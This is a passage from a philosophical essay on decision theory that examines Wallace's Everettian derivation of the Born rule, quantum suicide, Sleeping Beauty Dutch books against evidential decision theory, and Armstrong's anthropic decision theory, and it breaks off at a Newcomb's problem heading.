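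Baker also considers a defender who accepts the circle. This defender starts with the Born rule, uses it to identify the branches and then proves it, so her beliefs at least support one another. Baker objects that people are rarely, if ever, justified in adopting a circle of beliefs if they don't already hold any of them.

Wallace answered the charge in his 2012 book, *The Emergent Multiverse*. According to Mandolesi's *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2018), Wallace's answer assumes that in a reasonable physical theory, a small change to the quantum state won't drastically alter the worlds that emerge from it. Mandolesi replies that the dispute is over whether many worlds is reasonable in this sense. Until someone proves the Born rule, deleting a small component of the state may delete a whole world and its inhabitants.

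He adds that if we may neglect small components from the start, we can use Everett's simpler argument from 1957 instead of Wallace's proof. Everett showed that if a measure of branches is unchanged by further branching, it must be their weight. He also showed that the total weight of branches whose statistics depart from the Born rule shrinks toward zero as experiments accumulate.

The proof is less circular than it looks, though. It assumes that very small weights are negligible and concludes that a weight of 2/3 counts exactly twice as much as a weight of 1/3, and someone could accept the assumption without yet accepting the conclusion. But a believer in quantum immortality has no reason to accept even the assumption, because after many rounds of the lottery she survives only in branches of tiny weight.

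Two papers from 2026 make broader versions of the complaint. *Summing to Uncertainty* (Zhang 2026) examines five derivations of the Born rule, including Deutsch's and Wallace's, and argues that they all need additivity, the assumption that the value of a group of outcomes is the sum of the values of its members. It also shows that additivity doesn't follow from two weaker assumptions, that all the outcomes together have the value 1 and that an outcome's value doesn't depend on what else one measures. Suppose there are two outcomes, each with a share of 1/2, and the value of an outcome or group is the square of its share. Both assumptions hold, but each outcome has the value 1/4, so their values add up to 1/2, while the pair has the value 1. In Wallace's proof, the natural place to look for additivity is the division of the larger branch, where branching indifference and diachronic consistency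 let the agent exchange one branch for two halves.

Adlam and Barandes argue that no deduction can yield probabilities from premises that contain none, so believers in many worlds have to add principles. Adlam and Barandes think any principle strong enough to yield probabilities either conflicts with the theory's physics or lacks justification. But needing extra principles doesn't make a proof circular. Wallace derives one rule for choosing from other rules for choosing, and people could have good reasons to accept the axioms before they know what the axioms imply.

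### Are the axioms requirements of rationality?

One reason to accept the axioms of ordinary decision theory is that people who follow them tend to do well. Someone who makes many favorable bets will probably end up ahead. Mandolesi argues that a believer in many worlds can't defend Wallace's axioms in the same way. If she makes a hundred bets, every sequence of wins and losses occurs in some branch. To say that her strategy does well in most branches, she needs a way to measure sets of them. On Wallace's own view she can't count them, and measuring them by weight would assume the Born rule, which the axioms are meant to derive.

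Mandolesi also gives an example in which the axioms are less innocuous than they sound. Bet A pays $1,000 on up and costs $100 on down, with equal weights, and the agent would gladly take it. Bet B pays $1,000 on up and nothing on down. Bet C is the same as B, except that the successors who get nothing go on to play A. Since those successors want to play A, diachronic consistency requires the original agent to prefer C to B.

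This is right if branches count by weight, because C pays $1,000 on three-quarters of the total weight and loses $100 on the other quarter. But suppose the agent doesn't yet accept that weight matters. B gives some of her successors $1,000 and others nothing, while C gives some $1,000 and leaves others $100 poorer. She might reasonably prefer B unless she believes that C makes the group that gets $1,000 larger in some meaningful sense. Mandolesi concludes that the axiom presupposes some measure of how much each group of branches matters, even if the agent doesn't know which measure it is.

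He finds a smaller circularity in branching indifference. If a "reward" is a sum of money, an extra measurement clearly leaves it unchanged, but the agent might still care about the measurement. If a "reward" includes everything she cares about, the measurement leaves it unchanged only if she is already indifferent to branching, which is what the axiom was supposed to establish.

Huw Price disputes the axioms on different grounds. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, he argues that many worlds gives agents something new to have preferences about. An agent who takes a gamble will have many successors instead of a single future, and she may care how rewards are distributed among them. Foad Dizadji-Bahmani, whom Mandolesi lists among the critics of branching indifference, argues that Wallace hasn't shown the axiom to be rational, and defends counting branches as a rational alternative.

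Wallace replies with a catalogue of rival rules, showing where each departs from the axioms. The table gives the main ones.

| Rule | What the agent does | What it breaks, according to Wallace |
|---|---|---|
| Branch counting | Gives every branch equal importance | Branching indifference combined with diachronic consistency |
| Fatness | Cares more about branches in which she weighs more | Diachronic consistency |
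| Fake state | Takes her weights from a quantum state other than the real one | State supervenience |
| Contextual rules | Lets a result's importance depend on what else she measures | State supervenience |
| Distributive justice | Refuses to let one successor suffer for the benefit of others | Solution continuity, or nothing |
| Variety | Prefers a mixture of two rewards across branches to either one everywhere | Diachronic consistency, or nothing |

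Branch counting shows how the catalogue works. A measurement with two results pays $100 on one of them, so an agent who counts branches values it at $50. If the successor with the money then makes another two-result measurement, two of the three branches contain $100, and the value rises to about $67. The original agent therefore wants her successor to make the second measurement, even though the successor doesn't care about it.

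David Albert offered the fatness rule as a joke with a serious purpose. An agent who follows it cares more about some branches because there is "more of him" there. Wallace objects that such an agent will want her lucky successors to gain weight and her unlucky ones to diet, whatever they themselves want. He is more accommodating to Price, allowing that an agent who cares about fairness among her successors can assign a very low utility to suffering and still follow the Born rule. She breaks an axiom only if she refuses to accept any suffering, however small the weight of the branch.

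The catalogue shows that some apparently harmless rules have strange consequences. It can't show that every rule outside the axioms is irrational, because Wallace uses the axioms to define rationality. For this reason, Mandolesi calls them "preference axioms" rather than axioms of rationality. It is also unclear whether the Born rule passes its own test. *Has the Born rule been proven?* (Finkelstein 2009), a self-described lighthearted comment on Wallace's paper, argues that an agent who follows the Born rule must herself have concerns that her descendants lack.

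### Weights as care and weights as confidence

If an agent knows that every outcome will occur, it is odd to describe her as uncertain about which one will. In *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, Greaves (2003) accepts this but keeps the proof. She argues that a believer in many worlds needs only a principle of rationality, not uncertainty about the future. On this view, weights measure how much the agent should care about each successor. If the agent's tails successors have twice the total weight of her heads successors, she should give their interests twice as much consideration, much as a parent might divide money between two children with unequal claims.

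Greaves's reading makes the proof easier to interpret, but it doesn't supply a new reason for the axioms. Someone who asks why she should care about branches in proportion to their weight will get the same argument about erasing records and dividing branches. The reading does change what a critic has to prove, because it implies that a person who ignores weights has made no mistake about what will happen and, if she is at fault, it is for what she cares about.

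Charles Sebens and Sean Carroll restore uncertainty by placing it after the branching, as Vaidman did with his sleeping experimenter. They assume that an experimenter's confidence in being a particular copy should depend only on the physical state of herself and her apparatus. From this they derive that she should be equally confident of being in each of several branches of equal weight. They then divide larger branches into equal parts, much as Wallace does, and arrive at the Born rule.

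Their premise is about belief, so they don't need Wallace's axioms about preference. It is still an extra principle, and Adlam and Barandes think that strategies appealing to self-locating uncertainty cannot succeed. The approach also doesn't cover instant death, which leaves no interval of ignorance. As Baker points out, anyone who can still wonder which branch she is in already knows that she survived.

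### What the axioms say about quantum suicide

Wallace's catalogue doesn't include an agent who ignores the branches in which she is dead, but her rule resembles Albert's fatness rule. She multiplies each branch's weight by 1 if she is alive in it and by 0 if she isn't, then rescales the results to add up to 1. So we can ask which axiom she breaks.

Suppose first that death comes after a delay, as in Jack's variant of Szegedy's game, where the losers learn that they have lost before they die. Before the draw, the agent would give nothing to cancel the deaths. After the draw, her losing successors would much rather live, and cancelling the deaths wouldn't affect the winning one. Her preferences therefore violate diachronic consistency, which requires her to prefer before the draw that nobody be killed.

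Wallace's reason for the axiom applies fully here, because the agent is planning against someone who will resist. Using it against her doesn't beg the question, because the complaint that she is planning against such a person doesn't involve branches without survivors. It would also apply to an agent who planned to rob her unlucky successors.

She also violates solution continuity. She prefers staying as she is to dying in every branch, but she accepts a gamble if it leaves a branch of any weight in which she lives and has won $1,000. An arbitrarily small change to the fatal act therefore reverses her preference. According to Wallace, no physical agent can draw such fine distinctions. She can reply that she will never need to. Mandolesi points out that quantum states tend to spread until they have a tiny component in nearly every macroscopic condition. If so, no real act would kill her in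 every branch, and she would never face the case where her preference reverses.

Instant death is a harder case. If the measurement and the killing are a single event, the fatal branch never contains a successor who wants to live. The agent isn't in conflict with any later self, so Wallace's reason for diachronic consistency no longer applies. She can also use the exemption in the axiom by declaring the fatal branch null.

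Wallace's nullity lemma, that a branch is null only if its weight is zero, seems to prevent this. If an agent doesn't care what happens in some branch with a tenth of the weight, she can't care about any other branch with a tenth of the weight either, because by the earlier steps of the proof, only weights and rewards affect her preferences. But she could split her whole future into ten such branches, and then she wouldn't care what happened in any of them.

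The argument works against someone who ignores a branch because its weight is small, but the believer in quantum suicide ignores the fatal branch because she is dead in it. To extend her indifference from that branch to others, the lemma relies on reward availability, the axiom that any reward can be had in any branch. But she can't receive $1,000 in a branch where she is dead, at least not in any sense that matters to someone who cares only about her own experiences.

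Permanent death doesn't fit into Wallace's framework. One of its background conditions is that some further act is available after any act, and reward availability then makes every reward attainable again. His informal gloss on the lemma contains the same assumption. He writes that a branch is null exactly when it contains none of the agent's future selves, but he proves that a branch is null exactly when its weight is zero. The two statements agree as long as every branch with nonzero weight contains a future self, which is not true in quantum suicide.

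Wallace could treat this as a harmless idealization. He says decision theory concerns the preferences an agent would have if she were offered a choice, including choices she will never get. The mother in Turchin's example has preferences about what her child receives in the branches where she is dead. But a purely selfish agent need not have any such preferences, and the axioms don't require her to.

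### The assumption about values

Baker identifies the missing assumption more directly. In a quantum suicide experiment with equal weights, the experimenter's successors have a total weight of only 1/2. If the possible outcomes were her successors, their probabilities would add up to 1/2, which makes no sense. He concludes that the outcomes must be branches, whether or not anyone survives in them. Greaves's measure of care then has to cover what happens in each branch, not just the people in it.

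Baker thinks this commits believers in many worlds to the view that an agent's preferences can extend beyond her own experiences. He finds that an awkward requirement for a physical theory, and says that anyone who thinks only experiences have value would have to reject many worlds. That conclusion seems too strong, because a selfish player who assigns 0 to branches where she is absent also declines Turchin's lottery. Blocking quantum suicide requires only that those branches still count in the sum.

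Wallace argues for that premise separately when he discusses quantum suicide on pages 369 to 372 of *The Emergent Multiverse*. According to O'Brien in *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, he calls the believer's position "sensationalism" and his own "deflationism". He relies on the comparison with death in a single world and on Papineau's case for weighing results in every branch, rather than on the theorem, and admits he has no knock-down argument.

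O'Brien replies that the dispute is over whether oblivion belongs among the outcomes at all. O'Brien is right about instant death, where reward availability and the background condition exclude the believer's case before the proof begins. But O'Brien is too generous to the believer when death is delayed, because her successors are then alive to disagree with her, and diachronic consistency applies to them as it does to anyone.

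One could close the gap with a new axiom requiring agents to count every branch. O'Brien objects that the Born rule can be derived without it, so its only purpose would be to defeat quantum immortality. He also rejects the argument that agents who decline deadly lotteries are more rational because they achieve their goals more often. "More often" here means "in a greater weight of branches", and believers in quantum immortality don't accept that measure when the remaining branches are empty. Mandolesi's objection to defending the axioms by their results applies here too, although this argument comes from a critic of quantum suicide.

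The Born weights can still support a limited objection to the quantum suicide argument without begging the question. Some gamblers reason that since every outcome happens, a prize in any branch is as good as certain. By that reasoning, a harmless lottery ticket would also be worth its top prize, which Wallace's axioms rule out without any reference to death. A gambler who accepts the axioms for ordinary bets must therefore accept that weight matters among the branches where she is alive, and she needs a further reason to ignore the weight of the branches where she is dead.

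The experimental success of the Born rule doesn't close the remaining gap. Adlam and Barandes note that physicists have confirmed its predictions, in some cases to 13 decimal places. But an agent who leaves out the branches where she is dead keeps the relative weights of all the others, so in an experiment where nobody dies, she predicts the same statistics as everyone else.

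## Sleeping Beauty: testing evidential decision theory by sure-loss bets

Most tests of a decision theory rely on a disputed judgment, such as whether an agent should pay Omega or count the branches where she is dead. A Dutch book, which is a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens, seems not to need one. If a bookie who knows no more than the agent can sell her such a set, she has failed by her own standards, because she wanted the money. Philosophers have used the Sleeping Beauty problem to construct Dutch books against EDT. The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but it counts against EDT only under further assumptions.

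### The problem and the rules for updating

In Adam Elga's 2000 version, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all this in advance. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

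Elga answered 1/3, by an argument that Briggs sets out in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony* (2009). If the coin landed tails, Beauty can't tell Monday from Tuesday, so tails-on-Monday and tails-on-Tuesday are equally likely. If she learned that it was Monday, she should be 50% confident of heads, since the researchers might not toss the coin until Monday night. So heads-on-Monday is as likely as tails-on-Monday, and all three possibilities get 1/3. David Lewis answered 1/2, arguing that Beauty learns nothing on waking that she didn't expect on Sunday. Philosophers call the two camps thirders and halfers.

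Lewis also held that on learning it was Monday, Beauty should become 2/3 confident of heads. Kai Draper and Joel Pust showed that a bookie can exploit this by selling her one bet on Sunday at even odds and an opposite one on Monday at two to one. Many later halfers, known as double halfers, therefore hold that she should stay at 1/2 even after learning it is Monday.

These answers follow from general rules for updating on one's own existence. Anthony DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) compares three such rules. In the table, each waking counts as a separate observer.

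| Rule | How strongly it favors a possible world | Beauty's confidence in heads |
|---|---|---|
| Self-indication assumption (SIA) | In proportion to the number of observers there who have her evidence | 1/3 |
| Self-sampling assumption (SSA), wide reference class | In proportion to the share of all observers there who have her evidence | Between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| SSA, minimal reference class | Equally, as long as at least one observer there has her evidence | 1/2 |

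The wide version of SSA gives a range because Beauty's confidence in heads depends on how many other observers exist. If the wakings are the only observers, all of them have her evidence however the coin lands, and her confidence stays at 1/2. With eight other observers, the share who have her evidence is 1/9 on heads and 2/10 on tails, so her confidence in heads falls to 5/14, or about 0.36. It approaches 1/3 as the number of other observers grows.

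### Briggs's bets

Briggs (2010) imagines a bookie who offers Beauty one bet on Sunday and another each time she wakes. The amounts are in dollars, and ε is a small bonus, say ten cents, to make each bet attractive.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | wins 15 + 2ε | loses 15 − ε |
| Waking bet, each time | loses 20 − ε | wins 5 + ε |
| Number of wakings | 1 | 2 |
| Total if she accepts every bet | loses 5 − 3ε | loses 5 − 3ε |

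On tails she wins the waking bet twice, for a total of 10 + 2ε, which is less than she loses on the Sunday bet. If ε is ten cents, she loses $4.70 overall however the coin lands.

Anyone who thinks the coin is fair will accept the Sunday bet, which is worth 3ε/2 on average. Whether Beauty accepts the waking bet depends on her credence and on her decision theory. Suppose she is a thirder who follows EDT. If the coin landed tails, she is sure to choose the same way on both days, because nothing in her situation differs between them. Accepting now is therefore evidence that she wins twice on tails, and the bet is worth

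1/3 × (−20 + ε) + 2/3 × 2 × (5 + ε) = 5ε/3.

She accepts, which completes the Dutch book. A thirder who follows CDT counts only the bet in front of her, because she has no influence over the other day. For her, the bet is worth

1/3 × (−20 + ε) + 2/3 × (5 + ε) = −10/3 + ε,

and she refuses.

The bookie must not trick Beauty, or her loss would show only that she was badly informed. Suppose he sold her a $15 ticket on Sunday that pays $30 on heads, and then, on Monday only, a $20 ticket that pays $30 on tails. She would pay $35 and get back $30. But if she knew the scheme, she would infer from the second offer that it was Monday and turn it down. In *Beauty and the Bets*, Hitchcock (2004) avoids this problem by having the bookie sleep, wake and forget on the same schedule as Beauty, so he must offer the same bet at every waking. Briggs's bets meet this condition.

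Hitchcock's own Dutch book was aimed at halfers. On Sunday, Beauty pays $15 for a ticket worth $30 on tails, and at each waking she pays $10 for a ticket worth $20 on heads. She loses $5 either way. A halfer who follows CDT considers every ticket fairly priced, so a tiny discount makes her buy. A halfer who follows EDT notices that if she buys on waking, she buys twice on tails. Her expected value from buying is 1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 20 = −5, so she refuses.

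| | Confidence of 1/2 in heads | Confidence of 1/3 in heads |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Loses to Hitchcock's bookie | Safe |
| EDT | Safe | Loses to Briggs's bookie |

The pattern comes from how often an agent counts the extra waking on tails. Let P(W) be the probability of a world W on Sunday, N(W) the number of wakings in it and X(W) what one bet pays there. Briggs proves that an agent is immune to Dutch books if she accepts a bet exactly when

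Σ P(W)·N(W)·X(W) > 0.

A thirder multiplies by N(W), the number of wakings in world W, when she sets her credence in W, and an agent who follows EDT multiplies by it when she calculates her winnings in W. A thirder who follows EDT therefore counts the wakings twice, while a halfer who follows CDT doesn't count them at all.

The double count can cost her money even without a bookie. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (Conitzer 2017) describes a game in which Beauty chooses Left or Right whenever she wakes. Left pays 5 on heads, and Right pays 2 per waking on tails. On Sunday, the expected payoff is 2.5 for Left and 2 for Right. But when she wakes, a thirder who follows EDT values Left at 5/3 and Right at 8/3, so she picks Right and does worse on average.

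### What to give up

Briggs recommends fitting the update rule to the decision theory, so supporters of EDT should be halfers and supporters of CDT should be thirders. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, pair the theories in much the same way and compare each pair with the best plan made in advance. Briggs also argues for the pairing without using money. Beauty should be a thirder if she wants to minimize her total inaccuracy over all her wakings, and a halfer if she wants to minimize her average inaccuracy within each possible world. Briggs thinks the total is the right measure for someone who cares about what each belief causes, and the average for someone who treats one waking as evidence about the others.

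The bets can also be a reason to change the decision theory. Briggs offers a modest argument of this kind, based on Michael Titelbaum's Technicolor Beauty. A friend leaves a red paper in Beauty's room on one day and a blue paper on the other, in an order decided by a die roll. The color gives her no information about the coin, but a halfer who sees red rules out the world in which the coin landed heads and Monday's paper was blue. Three equally likely worlds remain, only one with heads, so her confidence in heads drops to 1/3. The same happens if she sees blue. A thirder's confidence is 1/3 with or without the paper. Because a follower of EDT must be a halfer to avoid a sure loss, Briggs counts this instability as a weak reason to favor CDT. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, defending the halfer's credence and answering Hitchcock's bets by rejecting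 CDT for this problem.

A more radical option is to keep EDT and stop updating, as UDT does. DiGiovanni discusses an example from Paul Christiano in which an agent is 50% confident of a mathematical statement, and a calculator that is right 99% of the time shows "true". Christiano thinks she should obviously bet at 99%. Now suppose a hundred copies of her each consult a separate calculator. If the statement is true, 99 of them see "true", and if it is false, one does. An agent who updates reaches odds of 99 to 1. If she follows EDT and cares about all the copies' winnings, she also counts 99 winning bets for each losing one, so she will bet at up to 9,801 to 1. Christiano avoids this by dropping the updating, so the agent stays at 50% and bets at up to 99 to 1 solely because of the number of bets affected.

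### DiGiovanni's defense

DiGiovanni thinks that an agent can reasonably keep both EDT and an update rule such as SIA. He first argues that Beauty takes the best option she has whether or not she can commit herself on Sunday. If she can, she calculates that always accepting the waking bet is worth about −$5, so she commits to refusing it and loses nothing. If she can't, she will wake up believing that tails is twice as likely as heads and that her choice goes with the same choice on the other day. Given those beliefs, she should accept, whatever she did on Sunday. DiGiovanni compares this to counterfactual mugging, where an agent should, if she can, promise in advance to pay, but has no reason to pay if she finds herself facing Omega without having promised.

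On this view, a sure loss spread over several days shows that Beauty is irrational only if rationality requires dynamic consistency. In *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, Hedden (2012) earlier criticized arguments that infer what rational agents should believe from how they behave over time.

DiGiovanni also objects that it is ad hoc to fit beliefs to a decision theory. Someone undecided between EDT and CDT would have to be undecided about the coin for that reason alone. Now suppose Beauty follows EDT but cares only about what she wins at the present waking. The doubling then disappears from her calculation. If she is a thirder, the waking bet is worth −10/3 + ε to her, so she refuses it. So if the purpose of her credence is to keep her safe from bookies, it would also have to depend on whether she cares about herself on Tuesday.

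DiGiovanni argues that the update rules can be supported without relying on bets. Take a world with n observers, k of whom have a certain piece of evidence. The probability that *I* have the evidence in that world is the probability that I exist there, multiplied by the probability that I am one of the k. If I am equally likely to be any of the observers, the second factor is k/n. If I was also sure to exist in any suitable world, the result is k/n, as in SSA with a wide reference class. If I was instead more likely to exist the more observers there were, the first factor is proportional to n and the result is proportional to k, as in SIA. A commenter on the post objected that the derivation assumes I could have been any of the observers. DiGiovanni claims only that this assumption is a plausible alternative to the view that each person was bound to be the observer she is.

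Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, treats the puzzle as one about how to update when losing information is unavoidable. Beauty can then choose a plan on Sunday for which credence to adopt on waking. Schwarz suggests elsewhere that the best plan may depend on whether we assess this choice by EDT or CDT. If so, we should expect a link between updating and decision theory, which answers the charge that the link is ad hoc.

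The best reply to the argument from commitment is that Beauty's case differs from counterfactual mugging, where the agent refuses to pay because she has learned how the coin landed. On Sunday, Beauty already foresees everything about her waking, including the bookie's offer and her answer, and she wants the same money throughout. Yet on Sunday she would give up almost $5 to stop herself from accepting a bet that she will consider favorable when she wakes. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, considers it the most telling feature of such cases that Beauty accepts a sure loss even when she understands the bookie's whole strategy.

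A thirder will answer that waking does give her evidence, even though she expected it. She can add that a thirder who follows CDT changes her mind about the coin in exactly the same way and loses nothing, which suggests the fault lies in combining SIA with EDT. One participant in the discussion compared this to two recipes for purple paint, one adding red before blue and the other after. Each recipe works, but anyone who follows both puts in too much red. DiGiovanni replied that the recipes share a purpose, whereas SIA is a rule for belief and EDT is a rule for choice. This is a fair defense of SIA as a rule for belief, but a weaker defense of the combination, because an agent who combines them and repeats the experiment every week, with no way to commit herself, will lose about $5 a week and consider every choice correct.

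### Conitzer's colored rooms

Briggs's proof that halfers can safely follow EDT assumes that Beauty has the same information at every waking. Conitzer drops this assumption. In his case, the researchers wake Beauty on both Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she again has no memory of Monday. Two coins determine the color of her room. Coin 1 makes Monday's room white or black, and Coin 2 makes Tuesday's room either grey or the opposite of Monday's color.

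On Sunday, the bookie sells her a $20 ticket that pays $42 if coin 2 lands grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he sells her a $24 ticket that pays $33 if coin 2 lands opposite. He sells nothing in a grey room.

| | Coin 2 lands grey | Coin 2 lands opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday ticket | +22 | −20 |
| Waking tickets | −24 (one ticket) | +18 (two tickets) |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

Suppose Beauty wakes in a white room. She can rule out the world with a black room on Monday and a grey one on Tuesday, which leaves three worlds. These were equally likely at the start, and each contains exactly one white-room waking, so SIA and both versions of SSA assign each a probability of 1/3. In two of the three, coin 2 landed opposite.

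If she follows EDT, she treats buying now as evidence that she also buys in the black room, since swapping the colors changes nothing that matters. The ticket is then worth 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = $4, so she buys it. She reasons the same way in the black room and loses $2 overall. An agent who follows CDT values the ticket at 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −$2 and declines.

Seen from Sunday, always buying the waking ticket is worth −$3. Conitzer attributes the mistake to selection bias. Beauty counts the black-room purchases that go along with her white-room purchase, but seeing white has ruled out the one world where buying in a black room loses money. Even the minimal rule requires her to discard that world, so minimal updating doesn't protect EDT. An agent who doesn't update at all keeps that world in her calculation and declines the ticket.

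Conitzer says that if a brain scan had shown that separate parts of Beauty's brain make the decisions in white and black rooms, she could deny that her choice in one is evidence about her choice in the other. But we can equally suppose the scan showed that the room's color has no influence on her choice. Even without a scan, one choice is evidence about the other, just as someone who sees Kim being kind to a person on her left will expect her to be kind to people on her right.

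Conitzer also gives a version without amnesia. Two women who reason alike share a bank account. One wakes whenever Beauty would have woken in a white room, and the other whenever Beauty would have woken in a black one. Together they buy the same tickets as Beauty and lose the same $2. Conitzer admits that a sure loss is less clearly irrational for two people than for one, but points out that the two women want exactly the same thing, unlike the players in a prisoner's dilemma.

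DiGiovanni cites Conitzer's case to show that bookies can also exploit the minimal rule, and adds a case of his own. Ten people sit in separate cubicles. If a fair coin lands heads, one of them, picked at random, gets a red jacket, and if it lands tails, all ten do. Everyone with a red jacket may take a bet that wins $(1 + C) on heads and loses $1 on tails. Before the toss, each person's expected gain in dollars from planning to bet is 1/2 × 1/10 × (1 + C) − 1/2, which is negative if C is less than 9. But under the minimal rule, someone who sees her red jacket still gives heads a probability of 1/2. If she cares only about her own money, she takes the bet for any positive C.

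This is a good answer to anyone who recommends minimal updating because it avoids losses. It is a weaker defense of EDT combined with SIA because, as a critic in the discussion pointed out, a flaw in one position doesn't excuse a similar flaw in another. Conitzer concludes that his case is a serious problem for EDT.

### What the bets assume

An agent who combines CDT with thirding avoids a sure loss on all of these bets. But Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) constructed a Dutch book against CDT in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, so anyone who treats a sure loss as decisive would have to reject both CDT and EDT. A speaker at the University of Oxford's *DPhil Seminar* (2023) presented a variant of Sleeping Beauty in which agents following either theory accept a Dutch book, and argued that accepting it is rational.

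Causal decision theorists have their own reason to doubt the test. Schwarz (2008), in *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, considers a halfer who wakes to a bet that wins $60 on heads and loses $40 on tails. Because she will choose the same way at both wakings, EDT values the bet at 1/2 × 60 − 1/2 × 80 = −$10. CDT counts only the present loss, which gives 1/2 × 60 − 1/2 × 40 = $10. Schwarz thinks she should follow CDT, because the −$10 measures how good the news of betting is rather than what betting causes. A halfer who loses to Hitchcock's bookie can therefore defend herself as CDT's supporters defend defecting against a twin, by saying that at each waking she did the best she could, given a choice on the other day that she couldn't affect. To reject this defense, a critic needs a view about correlated choices, the very issue that divides EDT from CDT.

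The test therefore still relies on judgments about what is rational. The arithmetic shows that a certain combination of rules loses money, but this loss counts against the agent only if her choices at different times must form a good plan, she cares about the money she wins at other wakings, and she is responsible for choices that match her current one but aren't caused by it. The test still has an advantage, because these are general principles that we can assess in cases that have nothing to do with sleep or copies.

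It is also unclear what the bets show about belief. *Bayesian Beauty* notes that many authors think halfers should not bet at odds that match their credences, which casts doubt on the common practice of defining credences by betting odds.

### Armstrong's anthropic decision theory

Dutch books fail to decide between SIA and SSA, and Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, takes this as a sign that probability is the wrong tool for these cases. His anthropic decision theory uses only the probabilities an outsider would assign, such as 1/2 for the coin, together with the agent's values and the links between her choices and those of others. He describes it as a version of UDT and FDT for problems about one's own existence.

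Suppose Beauty can buy, at every waking, a coupon that pays £1 on tails. If she adds up her gains across wakings, buying at price x is worth 1/2 × 2(1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1 − 3x/2, so she should buy at any price below £2/3. If she averages them instead, buying is worth 1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1/2 − x, so her limit is £1/2. She bets like a thirder in the first case and like a halfer in the second, though she assigns tails a probability of 1/2 in both.

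Selfishness is ambiguous. Armstrong imagines two otherwise identical people, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. On heads, only one of them exists, with equal chances for each, and on tails both do. If Beauty cares only about herself as a physical individual, a heads world containing only Snow White has no value to her. The coupon is then worth −x/4 + (1 − x)/2, and she will pay up to £2/3. If she also identifies with a psychologically identical Snow White who exists in her place, she will pay up to £1/2.

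| What Beauty values | Highest price | Bets like |
|---|---|---|
| A cause to which all her wakings contribute | £2/3 | A thirder |
| The total welfare of her wakings | £2/3 | A thirder |
| The average welfare of her wakings | £1/2 | A halfer |
| Herself, as one physical individual | £2/3 | A thirder |
| Herself, as anyone psychologically identical who exists in her place | £1/2 | A halfer |

To cover agents who aren't identical, Armstrong defines a *linking* as a restriction on the combinations of choices that two agents can make. A linking is self-confirming if it comes true when both agents believe it. "We will choose alike" is self-confirming for twins in a prisoner's dilemma, but "we will choose differently" isn't, because twins who believed it would still choose alike. An agent who follows anthropic decision theory adopts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would do the same,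 and then maximizes expected utility.

Armstrong applies this to two paradoxes that favor opposite conclusions about how many observers exist. The presumptuous philosopher, who is sure of the theory with more observers before anyone has run the experiment, relies on SIA. The doomsday argument, which goes back to physicist Brandon Carter, relies on SSA with all humans as the reference class. Suppose humanity will total either 200 billion or 200 trillion people, with equal probability, and you are roughly the 100 billionth. A random human is 1,000 times as likely to have that position if the total is smaller, so under SSA you should be almost certain that humanity will end early. SIA cancels this effect by giving the larger total 1,000 times as much weight, because it contains 1,000 times as many people. Switching between these two rules to avoid one paradox therefore leads to the other.

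In Armstrong's version of the presumptuous philosopher, a small universe contains one such philosopher and a large one contains a trillion trillion. As in Dai's version, a philosopher who adds up benefits across people should bet on the large universe, here at odds of a trillion trillion to one. Armstrong says a selfish philosopher ignores what the others win and bets at even odds. By Armstrong's classification, however, this holds only for psychological selfishness. A philosopher who cares only about one physical individual would still accept the extreme odds, but couldn't justify them by the benefit to others.

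For the doomsday argument, Armstrong compares two coupons that each pay £1 with probability p. Coupon X pays if humanity survives, in which case the total population will be Ω rather than a smaller number, ω. Coupon Y pays on an unrelated event. To someone who cares about average welfare, X is worth p/Ω, because it pays only when the pound is spread over the larger population. Y is worth more, at p × [p/Ω + (1 − p)/ω]. With p = 1/2, Ω = 100 and ω = 10, Y is worth 5.5 times as much as X. This agent bets as if she feared extinction, although she gives survival the same probability as everyone else. Someone who cares about total welfare has no preference between the coupons. Armstrong attributes the apparent fear to a quirk of averaging.

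These results explain the bets, but the doomsday argument concludes that extinction is *likely*, and Armstrong says he will "sidestep" the question of anthropic probabilities. Someone who accepts SSA could agree with every price in the table and still expect humanity to end soon. Armstrong concludes that we have no reason to fear extinction more than objective probabilities imply, but this depends on his further claim that the usual reasons for assigning probabilities fail here. Frequencies depend on whether one counts wakings or coin tosses, and Dutch books depend on how much the copies care about one another. This argument has some force and doesn't presuppose that the doomsday argument is wrong. But it won't persuade DiGiovanni, who thinks that beliefs need no justification from bets and should be judged by separate principles, such as spreading confidence evenly over possibilities one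 can't tell apart.

Without that further claim, using anthropic decision theory to dismiss the doomsday argument would be circular, because the theory starts from an outsider's probabilities, which already leave out the shift in probability toward doom. In Sleeping Beauty, Armstrong can justify that starting point by appealing to Sunday, when Beauty could have committed her later selves to a plan. But nobody existed before humanity to make such a commitment. Armstrong relies instead on a principle he calls "irrelevant outside details", which says that agents who face the same options, consequences and probabilities should decide alike, however they came to be there. He argues that if Beauty woke with no memory of Sunday, she shouldn't pay to get the memory back, because she wouldn't need it to make her decision. DiGiovanni's defense of EDT conflicts with this principle, because he sees no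 reason to decide from a point of view that the agent never occupied.

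## Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion: are verdicts or winnings better evidence?

The sure-loss bets against Sleeping Beauty depended on whether an agent should take account of choices that match her own but that she doesn't cause. Newcomb's problem raises the same question without sleep or amnesia. Agents who follow EDT end up far richer in it, and EDT's supporters cite the winnings as evidence for the theory. CDT's supporters have long cited the smoking lesion, where most people think EDT gives bad advice.

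### One box or two

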